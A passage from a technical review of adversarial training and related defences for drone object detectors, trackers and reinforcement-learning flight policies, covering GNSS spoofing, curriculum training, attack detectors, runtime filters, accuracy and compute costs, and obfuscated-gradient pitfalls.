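Liang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible defence, along with adding randomness to the gates or making their on-off decisions gradual, but they tested only the attack. Standard PGD may produce poor training examples for these trackers because it follows the gradient of the loss, which doesn't show the sudden jump when a gate flips. A designer could instead attack the gate scores during training and penalise scores close to the threshold. This would give each gate a margin, much as adversarial training moves a classifier's decision boundary away from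 its data.

### Predicting position from a series of readings

Drones also use networks to predict their path or state from earlier readings. An attacker can alter those readings, for example by spoofing GNSS signals.

*DPAD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with a way of choosing between models. One component estimates how strongly an attacker has altered the input, and the system then uses either the original model or a defence sub-model suited to that strength. In principle, this avoids the usual loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, because those go to the original model.

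On the UAV_Delivery dataset, DPAD reduced prediction error by about 80% under a mixture of attacks and kept high accuracy on clean readings. It took 2.7 milliseconds per sample. Adding statistical features to the strength estimator raised its R² from 0.685 to 0.943, where 1 means perfect estimates. These results come from recorded data, so they don't show how much better a drone would fly.

The estimator is also a learned model, so an attacker could try to fool it. Suppose the original model is wrong by 10 metres under attack, and the right sub-model reduces the error to 2 metres. If the attacker can alter the readings so that they still cause the 10-metre error but look clean to the estimator, the system chooses the original model and the benefit is lost. To do this, the attacker would maximise the prediction error while keeping the estimated attack strength below the level that triggers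 a defence.

A high R² is weak evidence that the estimator would withstand such an attack, because it measures average accuracy on attacks that may not target the estimator. In drone tracking, for example, PercepGuard's alarm missed almost every attack that Xie and colleagues designed to evade it. A designer could avoid the problem by running an adversarially trained model all the time, but would lose some accuracy on clean readings. Comparing that simpler system with DPAD, under attacks aimed at both the estimator and the predictor, would show whether choosing between models is worth the added risk.

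## Does it protect flight policies learned by reinforcement learning?

Adversarial training has helped simulated drones cope with false position readings and disturbed manoeuvres. The protection can fail when an attack differs from the disturbance used in training, and in one comparison an ordinary policy did better than several hardened ones. All the results below come from simulators.

### Disturbing what the policy observes

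In a state-adversarial decision process, the adversary alters the policy's observations. The drone's true state *s*, such as its position and speed, stays as it is, but the policy receives a false version ν(*s*) from a set of allowed changes *B*(*s*). Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise over π: minimum over ν of the expected sum of γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a*ₜ = π(ν(*s*ₜ)) and ν(*s*ₜ) is in *B*(*s*ₜ)

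Here *a* is the action, *r* is the reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward depends on the true state, because a collision happens in the real airspace whatever the drone's receiver reports.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) applied this formulation to delivery drones that broadcast their positions to each other. Each drone follows a fixed route and can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Every second, with probability *R*, the adversary replaces the drone's picture of the traffic with a false one. It can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 metres per second.

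The team computes the false observation in a single step instead of running PGD:

false observation = *S* − κ · sign(∇*V*(*S*))

*V*(*S*) is the total future reward that a second network, the critic, predicts from state *S*. ∇*V* is the gradient of that prediction, and κ is the largest allowed change to each reading. The team first trains a policy and critic on accurate observations, then freezes that critic and uses it to build the attacks for a second round of training.

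With accurate observations, the robust and ordinary policies were about equally safe. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions (drones passing within 100 metres of each other) until *R* reached about 0.25, and the robust policy had almost none until about 0.35. At *R* = 0.95, the robust policy had roughly 5 near-collisions per simulated episode and the ordinary one had 18.

Training also penalised the policy for choosing different actions on the true and false observations, much like the second term in TRADES. On its own, this penalty made the policy unsafe even without an attack. It worked only when the team added another penalty that kept the policy close to the original.

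There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The formula picks the false observation with the lowest predicted reward, and the critic learns to predict low reward when traffic is close, so the attack should usually make other drones look closer than they are. An attacker who wants a collision has more reason to make them look further away. The adversary also decides separately each second whether to attack, whereas a real spoofer can shift the reported position slowly in one direction so that the motion still looks plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) addresses a related problem by searching for small disturbances that harm the flight without alerting the position estimator.

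### Disturbing what the policy does

In action-robust learning, the policy observes the true state but the adversary interferes with its action:

maximise over π: minimum over π̄ of the expected sum of γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a*ₜ = (1 − α) π(*s*ₜ) + α π̄(*s*ₜ)

The adversary's policy is π̄, and α is its share of control. At α = 0 this is ordinary training, and at α = 1 the adversary has full control of the drone. If the flight policy commands a 10-degree roll to the right and the adversary commands 10 degrees to the left, then with α = 0.1 the drone rolls 8 degrees to the right. In another version of the method, the adversary takes full control at each step with probability α, so the drone would roll 10 degrees to the left in about one step in ten.

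Deshpande, Minai and Kumar (2021) used the takeover version in an early drone study, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control*. They trained a simulated 1.5-kilogram quadcopter to reach a fixed point and hover there. They compared DDPG, a standard learning method for continuous actions such as motor thrust, with its action-robust version, AR-DDPG, at α = 0.1. They then changed the drone's mass to between half and twice its original value and added random noise to the motor commands in up to half of the time steps.

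AR-DDPG earned more reward than DDPG when these conditions changed, although its reward still fell as the disturbances grew. It also did better with no disturbance, perhaps because the adversary had pushed the drone into situations it would otherwise rarely have met in training. The tests used random noise rather than an attacker, so they are better evidence about gusts of wind or an unexpected payload than about deliberate interference.

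A larger α prepares the policy for stronger interference but makes it harder to learn the task. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained policies with α between 0.1 and 0.4, repeating each setting ten times. As α rose, the rewards fell and became more variable. They chose 0.1, as Deshpande and colleagues had.

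### Raising the attack strength in stages

Panda and colleagues used that action-robust policy as the starting point for training against false observations. Their simulated drone flies to a target past moving obstacles. The policy sets how strongly the target attracts the drone, how strongly obstacles repel it and which way it goes around them. A path planner then turns these settings into a route.

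The training, which they call curriculum adaptation, works as follows:

1. The program starts with the action-robust policy, its adversary and the critic they share.
2. It alters the drone's observations with ten steps of PGD, within a budget ε that starts at 2.0.
3. For each altered observation, it computes the critic's value error, which is the reward just earned plus the reward now predicted for the rest of the flight, minus the reward predicted one step earlier. If the critic predicted 10, the drone earned 1 and the critic now predicts 7, the error is −2 (leaving out the discount γ).
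4. It squares and rescales these errors and compares them with a reference set from the previous stage. To do this, it sorts both sets by size and averages the differences between entries of the same rank. The result is called the Wasserstein distance.
5. It adjusts the critic to reduce that distance, then uses the critic to update the policy and the adversary.
6. After a set number of flights, the latest errors become the new reference and ε rises by 0.25. The program repeats the process until ε reaches 5.0.

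The policy learns from the critic's predictions, so the aim is to keep those predictions from drifting as the attacks get stronger. However, a steady distribution of errors doesn't guarantee that each prediction is right, because the distribution would stay the same if the errors in two situations swapped places.

The team then tested the policy under fixed GNSS spoofing, which adds a constant error to the drone's position throughout the flight. None of the policies had trained on this attack. The curriculum policy completed 99–100% of its missions at every level of air traffic, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust policies. An ordinary DDPG policy did much worse than the curriculum policy but better than several of the other robust ones. The policy trained with the state-adversarial method almost always failed, even though that method seems to match spoofing most closely.

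### Why an ordinary policy can beat a hardened one

A much simpler controller shows how robustness to one disturbance can make a drone worse at handling another. Suppose a drone has to hover at position 0. At every step it reads its position and moves back by a fraction *k* of the reading. The table shows how far from position 0 it ends up.

| Disturbance | Strong correction (*k* = 0.8) | Gentle correction (*k* = 0.2) |
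|---|---|---|
| A push of 1 metre per step, always the same way | 1.25 m | 5 m |
| A reading that is wrong by 1 metre, in alternating directions | 0.67 m | 0.11 m |
| A reading that is wrong by 1 metre, always the same way | 1 m | 1 m |

Training against the steady push favours strong corrections, because the readings are accurate and the drone should act on them. The drone should not react to every reading when the errors alternate, so training against those errors favours gentle corrections. Each kind of training therefore makes the drone worse at handling the other disturbance. Neither helps against the constant error that fixed spoofing produces.

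Gentle corrections also take longer. From 10 metres away with no disturbance, the gentle controller takes 11 steps to get within a metre of the target, while the strong one takes 2. Panda and colleagues counted a mission as a failure if the drone used up its 500 steps before arriving, and they report that spoofing led the other policies along increasingly inefficient routes. A cautious, already slow policy would have had fewer steps to spare.

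*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) reports a milder form of the problem in a simulated spacecraft. Adversarial training helped the lander under strong disturbances but made it somewhat worse under some weak ones.

### How far the 99% result goes

Mission success in this test didn't require avoiding collisions, so a drone could have flown too close to an obstacle and still succeeded.

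The team trained the curriculum policy without spoofing but used spoofed flights to choose the final version. They compared the policies saved at ε = 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 in flights with eight moving obstacles and a small constant position error, and kept the one from 4.0 because it avoided conflicts most reliably. The three policies had similar average numbers of conflicts, so this choice probably explains little of the gap between 99% and 24%.

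Differences in training may explain more. The curriculum policy started from a trained robust policy and was then trained further in stages. The state-adversarial policy had only 40 or 100 training episodes (the paper gives both figures), with ε fixed at 4.0. It might have done much better with a longer run and a gradually rising ε.

It is more informative to compare the curriculum policy with the action-robust policy it started from. Under the small position error, the original policy had more conflicts and lower, less stable rewards than the adapted versions. Raising ε in steps of 0.25 also earned more reward than steps of 1.0 or 2.0. This supports gradual training, but the team didn't test the same curriculum without matching the value errors, so it isn't clear how much the matching contributes.

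They also tested a spoofer that makes the drone seem further from the nearest obstacle than it is, with position errors that grow gradually to at most 8 metres. Most policies still reached the target. The curriculum policy earned the most reward, and its median flight took up to about 22% fewer steps than that of the best robust alternative.

The gap between the drone's perceived and true distance from obstacles was also the smallest. The team interprets this as a more accurate sense of risk, but the policy can't correct the false reading. The spoofer acts only near obstacles, so a more likely explanation is that the drone followed routes that gave it fewer chances to interfere.

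Panda and colleagues also offer a guarantee for unseen attacks. Leaving out the terms for limited test data, it has the form

change in expected reward ≤ *C* · *d*

where *C* is a constant and *d* is the Wasserstein distance between the value errors under the new attack and those at the end of training. The limit is useful only if *d* is small, and nothing forces an attacker to keep it small.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that similar value errors imply similar flight conditions, but the standard mathematical result is that similar conditions imply similar errors. Two very different situations can produce the same errors if the critic happens to predict both equally well. The guarantee is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the method will withstand a new attack.

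### Switching between robust policies

If no single α suits every attack, a drone could carry several policies and switch between them. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained action-robust policies with different values of α and kept an ordinary policy as another option. Switching adds a way to choose between robust policies, which still have to be trained.

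The program measures how far an attack shifts each policy's predicted rewards and gives the highest score to the policy with the smallest shift. For example, if the shifts are 2, 4 and 8, the scores are in the ratio 4:2:1. The program treats each score as the chance that the policy will do well, and usually picks a high-scoring policy while occasionally trying the others. Older results gradually count for less, so the choice can change when the attack changes.

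The policies trained with one moving obstacle and were tested with four. Under PGD and spoofing attacks, switching gave shorter routes and more conflict-free flights than robust policies that couldn't adapt.

Measuring the shift requires predictions for both normal and attacked observations. A simulator can supply both, but a spoofed drone has only the false reading and would need to compare it with records from earlier flights. Panda and Guo call the system "antifragile" because its performance should improve during an attack as it learns which policy to use. This doesn't mean the drone flies better under attack than without one. Switching can help only if one of the stored policies already copes reasonably well with the attack.

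### Detecting an attack on the guidance network

An attack detector leaves the flight policy unchanged and raises an alarm when the policy's decisions look abnormal. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) presents two such detectors for a simulated drone that uses depth images to fly through an obstacle course. A PGD-like attack on the images cut the share of courses the drone completed from 97% to 35%.

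Both detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each input, or each value inside the network, contributed to a decision. An altered image can change these contributions even when it looks normal to a person. One detector examines the SHAP values for a whole image and was 80% accurate. The other follows a smaller set of values from inside the network over ten time steps, and was 91% accurate and fast enough to run in real time.

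An accuracy of 91% can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose the detector is right 91% of the time on both normal and attacked flight, and an attack is under way in 100 of 10,000 checks. It would catch 91 of those attacks but also raise 891 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

The drone also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as landing or switching to another sensor. The 91% is a detection rate and doesn't show how many of the lost courses the drone would complete after responding to an alarm. Adversarial training could complement a detector by giving the drone a better chance of flying safely through attacks the detector misses.

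### Correcting observations during flight

A runtime safety filter acts at every step, without waiting for an alarm. Zongo and Wei tested two such filters on the delivery-drone task in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (July 2026), using a policy that had not been trained against attacks. Both filters start by assuming the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings, in which nearby drones are closer together and approaching faster than they appear.

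One filter gives the policy this worst case as its observation and lets it choose the action. The other lets the policy act on the original readings, but overrides its action if a hand-written safety rule predicts too little separation one second later. The team ran 100 episodes at each level of GNSS degradation. The table shows near-collisions per episode for the first filter, set to allow for position errors of up to 42 metres in each coordinate.

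| Degradation (*R*) | No filter | Corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all tested levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

In this study, *R* measures how severe the false reading is rather than how often it occurs, so the results can't be compared with those for Zongo and colleagues' robust policy. The attacker also hides danger by making other drones look further away, which is a more realistic threat than making it seem that there is danger when there is none.

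Correcting the observations cut near-collisions by about 90% on average, while overriding the policy's actions made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei explain that the policy had learned to resolve conflicts through a series of speed changes. A rule based only on the next second can interrupt that series, whereas a corrected observation lets the policy complete it using a more cautious estimate of the traffic.

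With accurate GNSS, however, the same filter raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. At these rates, it prevents more near-collisions than it causes only if GNSS is degraded at *R* = 0.25 in more than about a quarter of episodes, or at *R* = 1.00 in more than about 9%. These thresholds are rough because 0.02 and 0.08 represent only about two and eight near-collisions in 100 episodes.

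The filter also depends on a good estimate of the largest likely error, and it assumes the drone's heading is correct. This test used the filter instead of robust training. Zongo and Wei expect the two to work well together but haven't tested the combination.

Correcting a policy's commands can work when the attacker changes those commands instead of the observations. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies an attacker who overwrites the commands in the drone's memory before they reach the motors. It adds a small network that uses the drone's recent motion to restore the intended command. When the attacker altered one of the four commands, the drone completed 95% of its missions, compared with 50% for a robustly trained controller and about 40% for an ordinary one. When the attacker altered all four, it completed 67%, while the other two controllers completed none. An attacker who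 could overwrite the command after the added network had corrected it would bypass the defence.

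## What does it cost in clean accuracy, training time and data?

Adversarial training has lowered object detectors' scores on clean images by anywhere from less than 1 point to 24 points. It also makes each training step take several times as long and needs more data than ordinary training. Getting enough data is probably the hardest part for a drone developer, because labelled aerial images are scarce.

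### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable input equals the label 95% of the time. The other *d* inputs are weak, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean η*y*, where η is small.

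Suppose there are 900 weak inputs and η is 0.1. Each weak input has the right sign only 54% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore gives more weight to the average of the weak inputs than to the reliable input.

An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.2 can shift each weak input against the label, moving its mean from 0.1 to −0.1. The average of the weak inputs is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift moves the reliable input from 1 to 0.8, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only the reliable input is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

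Combining the two kinds of input doesn't avoid the cost. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong in only 1% of cases, but the reliable input is wrong in 5%. In at least four fifths of those cases, the classifier has to follow the weak inputs instead. An attacker can take an input whose reliable part is right and reverse its weak parts, which makes it look exactly like one of those cases from the opposite class. The classifier then gets at least four fifths of such inputs wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. In general,

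robust accuracy ≤ (1 − clean accuracy) · *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is how often the reliable input is right. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, because they come from the problem itself.

### Would more data or a larger network remove the cost?

Real images may not resemble the toy problem. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections. After they excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the gap between classes was at least three times the usual perturbation budget. A gap of twice the budget is enough to ensure that no altered image could have come from either of two classes, so they conclude that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They blame the trade-off on current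 training methods, which produce networks that do much better on training images than on new ones.

A gap between the images in a collection shows that some classifier could handle those images robustly, but not that it would also work on new ones. Data from the toy problem would have such a gap too, even though no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. Two samples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of the 900 weak inputs, well above the required 0.4.

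In theory, more data can eliminate the loss of clean accuracy in some problems but not in others. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a problem where ordinary and robust training reach the same best solution once there is enough data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified transformer, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Network size may also matter. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the available models are too simple for the robust version of the task.

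Robust models have come to lose less clean accuracy over time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same network design, the robust models lost an average of 8 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14 on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% in 2024, although the best ordinary model reached 91%.

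Bunzel also gives a larger loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, using similar designs where no exact match was available. That figure is probably too high, because the gap stated for the most robust CIFAR-100 model implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel lists for the substitute design on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset.

The strongest evidence for training on more data comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its largest CIFAR10 network reached 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% under a strong set of attacks. Ordinary networks of similar design reach about 95% or 96% on clean images, so the loss was only about two points, but training took 500 million image samples, most of them synthetic. The paper's fitted formula also predicts that robustness levels off near 90%, however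 much data and computing a developer adds.

One reason for this ceiling is that some attacks change what the picture shows. Three team members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network, and the team judged from their answers that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. CIFAR10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a car seen from a drone may cover even fewer pixels. A perturbation that leaves a large photograph recognisable might therefore hide a small aerial object from people too, in which case no training could recover it.

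### Robust overfitting

Continuing adversarial training for too long can make a network better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting. With ordinary training, by contrast, developers can usually continue for as long as they like without harming performance on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a CIFAR10 network's error on attacked new images fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

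The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. Rice and colleagues did this with ordinary PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, and matched the published result for TRADES. Much of the advantage TRADES first showed over PGD training may therefore have come from stopping at a better point.

Early stopping requires images kept out of training to show when robustness starts to fall. Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop, which makes their result look slightly better than it would be in practice. A developer with 780 aerial images who sets aside 100 for early stopping loses about an eighth of the training data.

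*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting is much milder at an attack budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255. A developer with little data may therefore get more from a small attack budget than from a large one.

### Why a few hundred aerial images are a problem

Robust training has to teach a network to classify all the altered images close to each training image correctly, and a small training set leaves large gaps between these groups of images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) tested this by training networks on progressively smaller sets. To reach any given accuracy on new images, the networks needed far more training examples when those images were attacked than when they were not.

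With too few images, adversarial training can reduce robustness. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes tests on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures, with an attack that changes the lighting. Adversarial training increased the error under attack when there were fewer than 200 training images and reduced it when there were enough. With 20 images, it made the network slightly harder to fool, but the increase in error on clean images outweighed that gain. The threshold of 200 applies to that task and attack. Detecting small cars is harder than classifying a bird picture, so a detector may need many more images.

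Scarce data may also explain why adversarial training failed for ARMOR's team, but it doesn't always have this effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data was scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. The training probably helps when the attacker's changes resemble variations the network should ignore anyway, such as a slightly thicker pen stroke.

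The quality of the images matters as well as their number. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) found that removing the lowest-quality 30% of CIFAR10 training images eliminated robust overfitting, while removing random images often left it just as prominent. This remedy is risky for drones, because the lowest-quality images may be the blurred or half-hidden cars that the drone most needs to recognise.

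Unlabelled footage is more promising. *ARMOR* points out that drones produce plenty of images but labels are scarce. Rice and colleagues found that adding unlabelled images was the only remedy that could improve on early stopping, although the results varied widely from one training pass to the next. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also lists unlabelled data among the ways to ease the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Flight policies avoid the labelling problem because a simulator can keep generating new flights for methods such as curriculum adaptation.

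### How much longer training takes

An ordinary training update runs the network forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the gradient. Every attack step also takes one forward and one backward pass. If the attack has *K* steps,

cost of an adversarial update ≈ (*K* + 1) × cost of an ordinary update

Ten attack steps therefore make each update about 11 times as expensive, and a job that took 3 hours would take 33.

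A more careful count gives a somewhat lower figure. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes when it computes gradients for the parameters, but only as much as one when it computes them just for the image. An ordinary update is then equivalent to three forward passes, and an attack step to two. Ten attack steps and one update add up to 20 + 3 = 23 forward passes, or 7.7 ordinary updates. TRADES needs extra passes to compare the clean and attacked images, so the team's own total is 27 forward passes, or nine ordinary updates.

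Two shortcuts reduce the training time. The first, "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses each backward pass to update both the model's parameters and the attack. It repeats this several times on each batch before moving to the next. With eight repeats, it makes one eighth as many passes through the data, so training takes about as long as ordinary training.

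"Fast" adversarial training, introduced by Wong, Rice and Kolter in 2020, uses a single large attack step (*K* = 1) from a random starting point. Each update takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones.

Fast training can suddenly fail in the way Mądry and colleagues saw with one-step attacks, leaving the network with almost no resistance to PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the clean image, 3.0 when a pixel changes by 4 and 0.3 when it changes by 8. A one-step attack that jumps to 8 finds a loss of only 0.3, so training treats the image as safe. An attack with smaller steps finds the loss of 3.0 at 4.

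Developers who use fast training should regularly test the network with PGD, because the one-step attack won't reveal the collapse caused by catastrophic overfitting. Researchers are still looking for a reliable fix. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for instance, proposes a fix based on how the attack's size is measured. Robust overfitting is a separate problem that develops more gradually and also affects training with many attack steps.

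### What a stored set of attacks costs

A developer who attacks the images once and stores the results does most of the extra computation before training starts. Winter and colleagues timed their attacks on one graphics card. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, so attacking all 5,011 VOC2007 training images would take about 61 hours. EBAD took 17 seconds per image, or about 24 hours in total, and CAA took 84 seconds, or about 117 hours.

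Training on the mixture of three quarters OSFD and one quarter EBAD would take about 52 hours, assuming that EBAD's strongest setting runs at the measured speed. For YOLOv3, the mixture would save training time and was also the better defence overall.

These times are manageable for a drone project. Each image can be processed independently, so eight cards would cut 61 hours to less than eight. For the 780 training images in ARMOR's main test, OSFD would take about nine and a half hours on one card. But the developer has to repeat the work for each new detector if the attacks are to match it.

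### What the drone pays in flight

Adversarial training changes the values of a network's parameters but not their number, so it doesn't increase the time needed to process each frame. Defences that clean each image, such as Jia and colleagues' method for trackers, add computation throughout the flight. Smoothing over many noisy copies of an image is far slower, and *ARMOR* puts it at thousands of network runs per frame. If one run took 10 milliseconds, 2,000 would take 20 seconds.

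Adversarial training can still have an indirect cost in flight, because a robust network usually needs to be larger. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that network size affects robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR10 results allows a rough estimate:

loss due to limited size = 6.69 / *N*^0.24

where *N* is the number of parameters. This part of the loss is 0.061 for their 316-million-parameter network and 0.158 for their smallest, which has 6 million. By their conversion from loss to accuracy, the difference is worth about seven points of robust accuracy. The true gap is probably larger, because the smallest network did worse than the formula predicts when trained on large datasets.

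A developer can partly make up for a smaller network by training it longer. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that halving a network from its most efficient size requires only about 10% more computing. But the efficient networks in their study have roughly 100 million parameters or more, while YOLOv11n has 3 million, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to a reduction that large.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that model size mattered more than the amount of data. Across 36 vision models, ten times as many parameters lowered the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for ten times as much data. The tests used random noise, masks and style changes rather than PGD, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

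Another approach, adversarial distillation, is to train a large robust network (the teacher) and then train a small one to copy its behaviour. This moves the extra computing from the drone to the ground. It isn't guaranteed to work, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* is mainly about why robust teachers can fail.

Drone networks often go through quantisation, which rounds their parameters to save memory and power, or pruning, which removes some of them. Either can change robustness without visibly changing clean accuracy. In the earlier worked example, one adversarial update produced the weights (2.138, −0.448), with a worst-case score of 0.14. Rounding them to the nearest half gives (2, −0.5) and a worst-case score of exactly 0, so the model no longer detects the car under attack. Rounding to whole numbers gives (2, 0) and raises the worst-case score to 0.8. In both cases,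 the model still detects the car when there is no attack.

A developer therefore has to attack the compressed network itself. None of the drone studies covered here hardened a detector, compressed it and then tested its robustness on an onboard computer.

### Clean loss against robust gain

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If hardening loses *C* points on clean images and gains *G* points on attacked ones, it raises the average score only when the attacked share of images is above

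*C* / (*C* + *G*)

This weighs errors on clean and attacked images equally. An operator who fears a single well-timed attack may accept more errors on clean images.

The table applies the formula to results from detectors, classifiers and trackers. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the attacks differ. Winter and colleagues probably used attacks built for the original detectors, while the PBCAT, ARMOR and AADN rows use attacks built against the hardened versions. ARMOR uses random patches instead of adversarial ones, and its baseline is a model fine-tuned with simulated weather. Its clean loss was much larger under motion blur, a result the table leaves out.

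| Study and test | Clean score | Change | Score under attack | Change | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues, YOLOv3, OSFD (mAP) | 75.8 → 73.5 | −2.3 | 6.6 → 69.1 | +62.5 | 4% |
| Winter and colleagues, YOLOv3, EBAD (50) (mAP) | 75.8 → 68.7 | −7.1 | 18.1 → 66.0 | +47.9 | 13% |
| Winter and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, OSFD (mAP) | 79.3 → 74.5 | −4.8 | 3.4 → 67.4 | +64.0 | 7% |
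| Zhang and Wang, attack on labels (mAP) | 72.1 → 48.0 | −24.1 | 1.5 → 29.1 | +27.6 | 47% |
| PBCAT, patches on people (AP) | 96.2 → 95.4 | −0.8 | 37.3 → 77.6 | +40.3 | 2% |
| ARMOR, patches on cars (confidence) | 96 → 92 | −4 | 14 → 62 | +48 | 8% |
| ARMOR, patches on cars (AP) | 100 → 100 | 0 | 95 → 97 | +2 | 0% |
| Kose and Zhou, aerial disaster images (accuracy) | 93.25 → 91 | −2.25 | 21–31 → 75–87 | +44 to +66 | 3–5% |
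| AADN, tracker, both images attacked (success) | 69.5 → 64.4 | −5.1 | 32.4 → 40.3 | +7.9 | 39% |

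## How well does it hold when the attacker adapts to the trained model?

Adversarial training has held up against adaptive attackers better than most other defences, but mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. Patches designed against an adversarially trained detector can still hide people from it. Few drone studies have tried such an attack.

The attacker has the advantage of moving second. Suppose δ₀ is the most harmful change for the original network, and θ′ stands for the parameters after hardening. If δ₀ is within the budget, then

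*L*( *f*θ′(*x* + δ₀), *y* ) ≤ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*( *f*θ′(*x* + δ), *y* )

A test that reuses old attack images measures how well the trained model resists those images, while an adaptive attacker searches for new ones that do the most damage to that model. The difference in damage can be large. In one test, AADN, the cleaning network for trackers, recovered only a third as much of the lost score after its designers retrained the attack against it.

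### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD finds harmful changes by following the gradient, so a defence can score well by making the gradient useless, even though the harmful changes still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and described several causes. Rounding can remove the gradient, randomness can change it each time the network runs, and a very long chain of calculations can make it vanish or explode.

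Researchers examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they could resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, staying within the attack limits each defence's designers had set.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows that adding another defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slightly brighter pixel gets the same code, which leaves an attacker with no gradient to follow. Its designers added adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR10 images. Athalye and colleagues treated the encoding as a smooth function when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, compared with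 about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The combined network did worse because it had trained against a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

The designers' own results contained a clue. Attack images made on another network cut accuracy to 67%, so they did more damage than the white-box attack. But a white-box attacker can also use those images, so full access should never make an attack weaker. Other warning signs are:

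- One large attack step works better than many small ones.
- Random changes fool the network where the gradient attack fails.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the change.

These signs can expose a bad test, but their absence doesn't prove that a test is good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass all five checks even when its score is due to obfuscated gradients.

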